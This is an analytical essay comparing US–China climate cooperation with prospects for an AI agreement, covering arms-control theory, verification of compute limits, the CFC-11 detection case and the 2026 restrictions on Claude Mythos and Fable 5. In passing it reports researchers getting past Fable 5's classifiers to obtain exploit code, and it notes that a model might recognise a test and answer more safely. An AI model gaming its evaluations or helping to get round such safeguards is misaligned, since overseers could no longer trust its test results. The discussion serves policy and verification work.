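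If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, each party needs close inspections to catch cheating. If the technology is also deeply integrated into the military and the civilian economy, those inspections reveal too much. An inspector who checks that a drone factory makes no armed drones also learns how the country builds its other drones and where to bomb the factory in a war. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and expect arms control to fail there, because the parties need inspections that neither can safely allow.

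They tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies. Some of these changed position over time, which made 29 cases.

| | Niche technology | Deeply integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Agreements were easiest to reach. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Many agreements, with limited inspections or none. |
| **Uses hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, often with intrusive inspections. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. Almost no agreements. |

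Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to distinguish over time, as happened with missiles and space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles, but Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans asked to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the Soviets kept their missiles in underground silos and launched larger space rockets from well-known sites. American analysts could tell the two apart in satellite photographs, so Washington stopped asking for inspections and the two countries agreed on limits.

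Dangerous uses of space technology have been hard to separate from useful ones. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. Three rounds of talks on these weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the only treaty in the dead zone, and it has no system for checking compliance. That fits the theory, because the parties never solved the inspection problem, but the treaty also shows that governments sometimes sign agreements they cannot check.

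### Where AI falls on the two scales

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. A model that plans deliveries for a supermarket can plan them for an army, perhaps with only a new instruction. An inspector might need to examine a system's inner workings to find out what it is for. But companies and armed forces are building AI into so many products and weapons that such access could expose many secrets the agreement doesn't cover.

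The prediction is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. AI was not among the 24 technologies, and the dead zone contains only five cases. Vaynman and Volpe also left out technologies that only support weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, because governments have had little reason to limit them. AI is arguably more like electricity than like a drone. If so, the failures to limit drones and satellites are an imperfect guide to AI.

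"AI" is also too broad a category for a treaty. Thousands of companies use AI models, but only a few can train the most capable ones, because doing so takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Frontier training therefore resembles nuclear technology more than it resembles other software, since it is hard to interpret from outside but happens in few places. Governments accepted inspections of nuclear plants partly because a visit to a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Even if inspectors could check a data centre without learning too much, they would not find separate training runs for good and bad purposes, because the same run can produce a model that helps both chemists and poisoners.

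Vaynman and Volpe suggest that where governments cannot limit a technology, they might limit what people do with it. Biden and Xi did this in 2024 when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which left both countries free to build any AI system they liked. But one side may learn of the other's breach only after the damage is done. Governments could tolerate that if the breach were a drone crossing a border, but not if it were the release of an engineered pathogen or the loss of control over an AI system. Rules on conduct are therefore better suited to military accidents than to the other catastrophic risks.

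### Fossil fuels and the military

Fossil fuels would also fall in the dead zone. A tank and a tractor can burn the same diesel, and nearly every industry and army depends on oil, coal or gas. If climate negotiators had to separate military from civilian fuel, they would face the same problem as the negotiators who discussed satellites. But they only need to limit total emissions. Governments can estimate most emissions from records of how much fuel a country produces, imports and sells, without tracking who burns each tonne.

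Carbon emissions are also easier to restrict because nobody wants them. An army burns fuel for its energy, and the carbon dioxide is waste. Solar panels, wind turbines and nuclear reactors can replace a coal-fired power station and supply the same electricity, although fighter jets and warships have no good substitute for oil yet. AI has no comparable way to remove the harm and keep the benefit. For example, people can use a model's knowledge of how software fails to repair software or to attack it.

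Armed forces still complicated climate talks, because fuel records can reveal where an army operates and how hard it trains. Before the Kyoto conference of 1997, the Pentagon pressed for exemptions. Governments decided there that countries could leave emissions from two sources out of their national totals: fuel for international flights and shipping, and multilateral military operations under the UN Charter. Emissions from bases and training at home still counted. In 1998 Congress went further and barred the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never ratified, from restricting American forces.

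The Paris Agreement neither mentions nor exempts armed forces. However, each country chooses what its target covers, and the reporting rules let governments merge military fuel with other categories to protect secrets. Many governments report little or nothing about their military fuel. Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory, two British organisations, estimated in 2022 that armed forces cause about 5.5% of the world's emissions. The estimate is rough because the reports have so many gaps.

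Climate negotiators could therefore largely exempt the military and still deal with most of the problem. An AI agreement with the same exemption would let an army build any model that the rules barred companies from building. If that model escaped control or someone stole it, the harm could be as great as if a company had built it.

### The US–China Clean Energy Research Center

The United States and China have also researched climate technology together. In November 2009 Barack Obama and Hu Jintao announced a joint Clean Energy Research Center, with a budget of at least $150 million over five years. Each country was to supply half, and companies paid part of the cost. The centre linked teams of universities, government laboratories and companies in both countries, which worked on cleaner coal (including carbon capture), electric vehicles and energy-efficient buildings. The governments extended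 it in 2014 to include research on the water used in energy production, and later added trucks. The second phase ended in 2020, and no third followed.

American companies worried that Chinese partners would copy their technology, so the two governments wrote rules on intellectual property into the founding agreement. In 2011 the teams added detailed plans for managing intellectual property. Partners kept the technology they brought, owned what they invented alone, and shared the rights to what they invented together. Anyone else who wanted to use an invention had to negotiate a licence. Much of the research seems to have run in parallel in the two countries and to have produced few jointly owned inventions, so the rules were not severely tested.

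Such rules settle who may profit from an invention. If a Chinese company had copied an American battery, the inventor would have lost sales, but a licence fee could have made up the loss, and the battery would still have cut emissions. No fee could compensate a government if its rival used joint AI research to break into its military networks. Ownership rules would therefore help with AI research, but they would not address the main worry, which is hostile use.

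### Which AI safety research can rivals share?

American and Chinese scientists already do some AI safety research together. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign partner of American researchers in this field, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Most American papers on AI safety still have no foreign co-author.

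Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks for a government in cooperating on AI safety. It could make AI more capable everywhere, since some safety methods also improve a model's performance. It could help a rival catch up. It could expose secrets that have little to do with AI, since researchers studying the threat of AI cyberattacks on a power grid, for example, need to know the grid's weak points. And it could let a hostile partner do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

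They then apply these risks to four kinds of research:

| Research area | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A method to confirm how much compute a training run used | Partners may need to reveal details of their hardware, or one may hide a backdoor that lets it fake compliance |
| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments may push for standards that favour their own companies |
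| Infrastructure | Shared computers and research software | A partner may use them to build more powerful models, or tamper with them |
| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do | Methods for drawing out a model's full ability may also improve it, and tests of cyber or weapons skills may reveal secrets |

They judge verification and shared protocols to be the less difficult areas, but do not advise governments to avoid the other two. Research on verification mostly concerns ways to confirm a claim that one side has already made, so it need not make any model stronger. Protocols are safe because they record what both sides already know, which also means they add little new knowledge. But the incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 needs this kind of work, because officials have not said which incidents call for an alert.

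Bucknall and colleagues set out to rank the risks, not the benefits. The benefits of research on evaluations might outweigh its risks, because a laboratory has to detect a dangerous ability before it can guard against it.

The United States has shared a safety technique with an enemy before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. They also did not make the weapons more powerful, but it is harder to guarantee that a safety technique for AI will not make AI more powerful.

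Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, sees "a fine line" between learning how to test for a new capability and learning how to build it. To test whether a model can help design a pathogen, researchers need to list the hardest steps, write tasks for each one and find the instructions that make the model perform best. A government that wanted such a model could train it on the tasks and use the scores to measure its progress. The instruction to "think step by step" is a harmless example of this overlap. Bucknall and colleagues note that it greatly improved language models' performance on many tasks, and that developers later built it into some models.

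As a rule of thumb, Sheehan suggests that Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure safety or capability that precisely. It also matters which capability improves, since a 2% gain in attacking computer networks may do harm that a 2% gain in translation would not. Where technical exchanges look too risky, Sheehan proposes that the two sides discuss their general approach to testing instead.

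### Access to Claude Mythos in 2026

Claude Mythos, the model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026, forced a company and a government to try to separate useful from dangerous uses in practice. According to Anthropic, an early version had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Both defenders who want to repair such flaws and attackers who want to use them to break in need to find them first.

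Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic at first limited the model to about 50 organisations, which could use it only for defence. They soon found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that none of the participants was Chinese and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access.

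People in China still benefited, because when a company repairs its web browser, everyone who installs the update is safer. But nobody used Mythos to protect software that only Chinese organisations run, and Chinese officials could not rule out that American spies would learn of the flaws before companies repaired them.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for everyone. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set them cautiously, accepting that they would block many requests that were probably harmless.

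Because harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even a good classifier blocks are harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of every million requests are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest will let 10 harmful requests through and block 19,980 harmless ones. Stricter settings that catch 99.9% but wrongly block 10% will let only one harmful request through but block 99,900 harmless ones.

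On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. To ensure compliance, the company switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time.

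The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reports that it gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that all eight succeeded. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but if its tests were sound, the order did not keep this particular ability from China. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the technique, though it was unclear what evidence they had.

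The order was also legally new. The Commerce Department had often sent private letters requiring licences for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). This order covered every foreign national. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the department cited the risk of the models reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. It also says the department had never before treated a model itself as a controlled technology, and had advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely was not an export.

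The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, while Mythos 5 returned only to a set of American organisations. MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in mid-July that the government was still restricting Mythos 5 to approved US users, whereas Anthropic says the controls on both models had ended. The practical difference was small, because Anthropic was still consulting the government before widening access. A later version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is available to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

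MacCarthy and Schonander accept that Chinese institutions could use the best American models to defend their networks, but they consider sharing those models so unpopular in Washington that it should stay off the agenda of the US–China AI dialogue. They propose that the two sides instead exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks. That may be the only realistic course, but it leaves out access to the models, which would protect Chinese networks most directly.

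### A climate counterpart to Mythos

Governments have no reason to place such restrictions on most climate technology. If an American company invented a much cheaper solar panel and Washington kept it from China, China would burn more coal and Americans would suffer part of the damage.

Among climate technologies, nuclear power is the closest counterpart to AI, because it produces little carbon dioxide but also has military uses. In October 2018 the United States tightened its controls on civilian nuclear exports to China, saying that China had diverted such technology to its armed forces. TerraPower, a company that Bill Gates co-founded, then abandoned its plan to build an experimental reactor with a Chinese state company. As with Mythos, American officials could not separate the useful technology from the dangerous, so they restricted both.

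But China could still cut its emissions with its own solar panels, wind turbines and reactors, none of which threatened the United States. A Chinese hospital that can't use Mythos to find flaws in its network has to wait for another developer to build a model as good. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months. If one of those companies is Chinese, its model will be able to find flaws in American networks as well as in the hospital's.

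## Can each country check what the other is doing?

The United States and China can mostly check what the other is doing about climate change. Governments report how much fuel their countries burn, outsiders can compare the reports with trade records and satellite data, and an error of a few per cent puts nobody in danger. On AI, each government can probably find the other's largest data centres but cannot tell from outside what the chips in them are computing. Inspectors could start visiting sites and counting chips now, but most methods of checking what the chips do without exposing their owner's secrets still need years of development.

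### Outside review of Chinese emissions

Verification dominated the last hours of the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in December 2009. E Magazine's *Chasing after China* reports that the chief US negotiator, Todd Stern, refused to sign any agreement without strict checks on China's emission cuts, and that Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama repeated the demand in the final two days. China refused to admit international inspectors. It had just promised to emit less carbon for each unit of economic output, but its officials said this promise was not open to international verification (The Washington Times, 2009). Inside Climate News' *Can China Do Transparency?* reports that they instead offered monitoring under Chinese law, with explanations on request and international exchanges that were "not intrusive".

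Governments had agreed two years earlier on "measurement, reporting and verification", but they disagreed about what it covered. Rich countries wanted to examine everything that large developing countries did to cut emissions. Eco-Business' *China climate goal faces test of trust* explains that China and others accepted checks only on projects that rich countries had supported with money or technology. Americans had some reason to be suspicious, because energy accounted for 85% of China's carbon emissions, a U.S. Congress roundtable heard, and people had questioned the country's energy statistics since the late 1990s. A Hudson Institute commentary argued that Beijing feared what foreign teams would discover about how local government worked in the Chinese interior.

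The Copenhagen Accord mostly followed China's interpretation. Projects with foreign support would face international verification. Developing countries would check everything else themselves, report every two years, and discuss the results with outsiders in a way that respected their sovereignty.

The Paris Agreement later put nearly all countries under one set of rules. Since 2024 each has had to report its emissions and its progress every two years, with some flexibility for poorer countries. Outside experts review the reports, and other governments can ask questions. But the agreement requires this process to be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive", which is close to what China offered in 2009. A committee can remind a government that its report is missing, but cannot penalise it. The United States, which had pressed hardest for transparency, missed the 2025 deadline for its yearly emissions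 inventory and left the Paris Agreement the following January.

China's statistics did turn out to be wrong. In 2015, after an economic census had revealed gaps in the data from small companies, Chinese statisticians raised their figures for past coal use by up to 17% a year. The correction for 2012 alone was about 600 million tonnes of coal, which releases more carbon dioxide than Germany emits from fossil fuels in a year. But the same year, Zhu Liu and colleagues tested Chinese coal, found that it contained less carbon than international estimates had assumed, and put the country's 2013 emissions 14% below those in other prominent inventories. Errors of this size make it hard to tell whether a country has narrowly met its target, but they gave China no advantage that the United States had to fear.

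Satellites can expose some errors in reported emissions. Japanese satellites have measured carbon dioxide since 2009 and American ones since 2014, and scientists have used the data to estimate the emissions of single power stations. But even a large power station raises the concentration above it by only around 1%, and forests and soils also absorb and release the gas, so national estimates from space have wide margins of error. Climate TRACE, a coalition of research groups, estimates emissions indirectly, using satellite images to estimate how hard individual power stations and factories are running.

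### How scientists traced banned CFC-11 to eastern China

Air measurements work much better for gases that have no natural source. One such gas is CFC-11, which manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. It destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere, so governments banned its production worldwide from 2010 under the Montreal Protocol, and they reported that production had stopped. If it had, concentrations should have fallen faster, because the only remaining emissions would have been leaks from old foam and cooling equipment. But by 2013 they were falling more slowly, according to NOAA (2021), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere.

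In 2018, scientists used measurements from remote sites around the world to show that CFC-11 emissions had risen, which suggested that somebody was making the gas again. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the rise to eastern China. The study used measurements from two stations downwind of China, one in South Korea and one in Japan, and traced the polluted air back to its origin with wind data and computer models. It estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes more per year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and made up at least 40–60% of the global rise.

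The measurements could not identify the industry responsible. However, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and the *New York Times* had reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were using CFC-11, and Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal plants, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. Emissions then fell sharply, as NOAA's figures show:

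| Years | Global CFC-11 emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | Eastern China (thousand tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Emissions of a raw material for CFC-11 and a usual by-product of making it changed in a similar way in eastern China. This supports the conclusion that factories there had resumed production and later cut it back.

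Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the global fall, but the network had too few stations covering other regions to show where the rest occurred. The treaty's members have since moved to extend the measurements, according to the University of Bristol. Some emissions of the raw material, carbon tetrachloride, also continued. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* uses some 12,000 air samples to estimate them at about 7,600 tonnes a year. These emissions do not prove a breach, because the treaty still allows factories to use the chemical as an ingredient.

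The CFC-11 case is the best example of environmental verification between rivals, because scientists detected a violation from outside China. But it took them about five years from the first signs to a public finding. That delay was tolerable for the ozone layer, since NOAA expects the extra damage to be limited. In AI, several generations of models can appear in five years, and a training run releases no distinctive gas that a station in another country could sample.

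### What would inspectors check?

An AI agreement could cover several different things, and each would need its own checks.

| What to check | Example of a rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Every advanced chip has a registered owner and location | Millions are already in use, and some have no known owner |
| Data centres | Countries declare every large site | Smaller sites look like ordinary buildings |
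| Training runs | No run exceeds a set amount of computing without approval | Training is hard to tell from other heavy computing |
| Model behaviour | Developers fix any model that can help to make a pathogen | Tests are immature, and the tested model may not be the one in use |
| Deployment | Developers test a model before releasing it widely | Military and internal uses are not public |

Models that anyone can use are the easiest to check. American officials can download a Chinese model and test it without asking Beijing. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) points out that such tests miss systems a government or company keeps to itself. A dishonest developer might also recognise a test and give safer answers.

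Baker and colleagues therefore start with computing power. A country would declare what its large data centres do. The other side would check that the declared models are the real ones and meet the agreed rules, then that the declared work accounts for all the computing at known sites and that there are no hidden sites. A government that wanted to cheat would exploit the step with the weakest checks, so excellent tests of declared models would be little use if it could train another model elsewhere.

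### How large is a forbidden training run?

If an agreement banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly where several governments have set thresholds, a run at the limit would need about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. This assumes each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its top speed, and so performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in that time. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including a share of the cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw about 45 megawatts, more than the average use of 35,000 American homes.

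Advocates of AI treaties disagree about where to put the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals. Four name a level of computing above which they would ban training: one sets it at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. Each tenfold change in the limit makes a 90-day run ten times larger or smaller:

| Limit (operations) | Chips needed | Power | Visible from space? |
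|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 MW | Probably not |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | Doubtful |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW | Yes, unless well hidden |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 MW | Yes |

The last column is based on the assumption that all the chips are in one place and on Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts. A stricter agreement is harder to check because it forbids smaller-scale activity.

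Progress in AI has the same effect. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years, which would require about 4,000 chips and 5.6 megawatts. Halving each year is a cautious assumption, since the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. Governments could keep lowering the limit and inspect more sites, or leave it unchanged and let increasingly capable models fall below it. Climate negotiators don't have this problem, because they limit the harmful gas itself.

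### What outsiders can see

Large data centres are easy to find because their chips give off so much heat that they need visible cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips needs cooling towers or big chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated classifier of satellite images that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that their detection threshold rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also doubt that anyone could rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

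Sales records help narrow the search. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. If those chips were comparable to the ones in the example, they could do about 30 training runs of 10²⁶ operations each at once. The chips are probably scattered among many owners, so this figure is an upper bound on what a country could hide.

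Finding a data center does not reveal what its chips are doing. The same chips can train an AI model, run one for customers or simulate the weather, and from outside all three mostly look like a large, steady demand for power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers using data on power use, network traffic and chip activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy. But the data came from a cooperative setting, and researchers have not systematically tested the method on operators who try to disguise their work. Ansari also found no published estimate of how often power readings alone would raise a false alarm.

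### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have proposed several ways to look inside. Their estimates of readiness vary widely:

| Method | What it could show | Readiness, as its proponents or reviewers judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip | Needs engineering but no new science |
| Remote location check | Roughly where a chip is | Software versions possible soon |
| On-site inspection | How many chips a site has, and whether they are running | Ready now |
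| Meter inside the chip | How much computing it has done | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 more to spread widely |
| Device attached to the chip | Whether its work matches what the owner declared | One version might take under two years to design and test |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Whether people know of a violation | Ready with little preparation |

A registry would track each chip from the factory to the data centre, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. This is practical as long as only a few factories, most importantly in Taiwan, can make the best chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers tracking chips more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to train one model across several sites. Chips that companies bought before the registry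 existed would be harder to account for.

To check a chip's location, a trusted server would send it a signal and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Few proposals come with a cost estimate, but Ansari cites one of less than $1 million to set up a network of several dozen servers and maintain it for several years. The system would have to protect the secret key that identifies each chip, or another machine could answer in the chip's place.

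Inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras without any new technology. As a last resort, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off chips if inspectors could not establish what the chips were doing. Inspectors would then keep checking that they stayed off. This would work at any site the inspectors knew about, but idle chips would cost their owners a lot of money. Inspections also need many people, and inspectors could miss what happens between occasional visits.

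Meters built into the chips could make constant visits unnecessary. The H100 already counts its operations, but its designers added the counters to find faults, not to withstand a government trying to falsify them. One proposed design would spread 10,000 small security circuits across less than 1% of the chip's area, but nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty would need most are also the least mature. Ansari also considers tamper-proof hardware unrealistic and suggests hardware that reliably shows signs of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do.

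Other devices would sit outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. The fingerprint is a short code that would change if anyone altered the data, and it reveals almost nothing by itself. If questioned later, the owner would have to show that the declared work matched the recorded traffic. The method doesn't need a processor that both countries trust, but it covers only the sites that have the recorders.

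Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that read traffic between chips, sensors that measure power and similar signals, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They consider the layers largely independent. If each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, three independent layers would detect it 87.5% of the time and six would do so more than 98% of the time. But a government that silenced its engineers would weaken both the interviews and the whistleblower programmes, so the real gain from combining layers would be smaller. Baker and colleagues expect the layers that rely on people to be ready first, and warn that a determined state could probably get round the technical ones until researchers solve many remaining problems.

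The published proposals also focus more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden sites to become impossible first as the limit falls. Their study covers only technical feasibility, not how Washington and Beijing would check each other's enforcement or what either would do after catching the other cheating.

### Why proof can threaten security

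A country may refuse inspection even if it isn't cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the conflict behind Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" affects arms control in general. An agreement needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country learns how to win a war.

A simplified version of the argument shows how the two limits interact. Suppose a country gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if the other side catches it. The country has no incentive to cheat if the chance of detection is at least G / (G + L). With G = 10 and L = 30, inspectors need a 25% chance of catching it. If G rises to 90 and L stays the same, they need a 75% chance. If the most intrusive inspections the country can safely accept would catch cheating half the time, an agreement is possible when G is 10 but not when it is 90.

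Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and that belief contributed to the 2003 invasion.

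The United States and the Soviet Union found a way around the problem when they banned land-based intermediate-range missiles in 1987. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but then realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own most secret factories, so the final treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of permitted missiles.

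Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that distrust alone would not prevent an agreement. If inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, rivals could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could inspect more. On this view, engineers who find ways to check AI without exposing secrets would do more for an agreement than diplomats who try to build trust.

AI data centres contain a lot that their owners want to protect. Inspectors with full access could learn how a company trains its models, see its customers' data or steal a model, which fits on a few storage drives. The armed forces or intelligence agencies may also use some of the machines. Even a complete list of sites would help an enemy that wanted to bomb or hack them.

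Inspection would also burden the two countries unevenly. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be safer for a country with a free press and privately run facilities, because outsiders already know more about such a country. That describes the United States better than China. Washington might therefore ask for more access than Beijing would grant, just as it asked for more than the other side would grant at Copenhagen and often during the Cold War.

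Many AI proposals aim for something like the missile sensor, a device that gives a narrow answer and reveals nothing else. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without requiring states or companies to reveal their secrets. But China and the United States would still have to trust the tools, and each would suspect any that the other had designed. An international body could run the checks, but both countries would have to believe that it was impartial and free of spies.

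The two countries could develop verification tools together, as Washington and Moscow did for nuclear agreements. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site while their governments were still rivals. Similar work on AI could begin with an ordinary commercial model that neither country considers secret.

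### Why inspection is less threatening on climate

Most of the information a climate inspector needs has little military value. Coal sales, power station output and steel production, for example, are already public in many countries. The main exception is fuel use by armed forces, which the reporting rules let governments obscure. Beijing's objections at Copenhagen were strong enough to keep inspectors out, but they concerned sovereignty, economic growth and embarrassment rather than fear of military defeat.

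Climate negotiators also need inspectors less than AI negotiators do. Carbon dioxide and CFC-11 drift out of the country that emits them, so other governments can measure them from abroad. Discovering a violation late does less harm, too. If China burned 17% more coal than it reported, the United States could correct the figures and change its own policy years later, but it might need to know about a secretly trained AI model within months.

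### Do modest commitments need verification?

The two governments could begin with a commitment that is easier to check. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without any inspections. Each ship took years to build, usually in view of spies and reporters, so a government could count on discovering a large violation in time to respond. The same governments could not agree on limits for aircraft, partly because they could not clearly separate the civilian aircraft industry from the military one.

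Coe and Vaynman's reasoning supports the reply. A few secret warheads matter far more under a total ban than under a limit of a hundred, so a total ban needs the closest inspection. Likewise, if an AI agreement let both countries keep powerful models and only required them to test new ones for dangerous abilities, skipping one test would usually bring less advantage than a secret training run would under a ban. G in the formula above would therefore be smaller, and weaker checks would be enough.

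The reply works for agreements to exchange testing methods or report incidents, where a breach brings little military advantage. It works less well for safety tests on the most capable models, because a government might be most tempted to skip a test or ignore its result when the model was both very dangerous and very useful to its armed forces. Agreements that are easy to keep could still build habits and contacts, but neither country would learn from them whether the other was training a model that could escape human control.

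Governments that want the option of a stronger agreement later would have to start developing ways to verify compliance years in advance. Ansari cites estimates that if chipmakers began developing tamper-resistant meters at the end of 2026, they would not be in widespread use until between 2032 and 2034.

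## Why does Taiwan matter more to AI talks than to climate talks?

Taiwan's factories make most of the advanced chips that AI companies use, so an agreement that limited AI, or even just counted the machines it runs on, would affect the island directly. Climate negotiators have never bargained over anything that Taiwan makes. A dispute over Taiwan can still interrupt talks on any subject, and one such dispute halted the formal climate talks for about three months in 2022.

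The dispute over Taiwan goes back to 1949, when the Communists won China's civil war and the Nationalist government moved to the island. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and has threatened to take it by force. Taiwan has its own constitution and elected leaders, but only 12 states recognise it. The United States switched its recognition to Beijing in 1979, and Congress passed a law that year promising Taiwan defensive weapons. *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026), a Hindustan Times article, reports that in 1982 Washington told Beijing it would gradually reduce those sales, and told Taiwan it would set no date for ending them. Washington and Beijing have argued about arms sales ever since.

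Issue linkage means making progress on one subject depend on concessions or conduct on another. A quarrel about Taiwan can stop talks on either climate or AI. AI talks are also linked to Taiwan because the island's products are part of what the talks are about, which has not been the case for climate talks.

### The suspension of August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. China responded with military exercises in six zones off the island's coasts and fired missiles over it (OPB, *China halts climate and military dialogue with US over Pelosi’s Taiwan visit*, 2022). On 5 August Beijing added eight diplomatic countermeasures, cancelling three military channels and suspending five kinds of cooperation (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022).

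| Channel | China's decision in August 2022 | Resumption |
|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | Suspension | November 2022 |
| Cooperation against illegal drugs | Suspension | November 2023 |
| Talks between regional military commanders | Cancellation | November 2023 |
| Defence policy talks | Cancellation | November 2023 |
| Meetings on military safety at sea | Cancellation | November 2023 |
| Return of illegal immigrants, legal help in criminal cases, cooperation against transnational crime | Suspension | Not in the November 2023 announcement |

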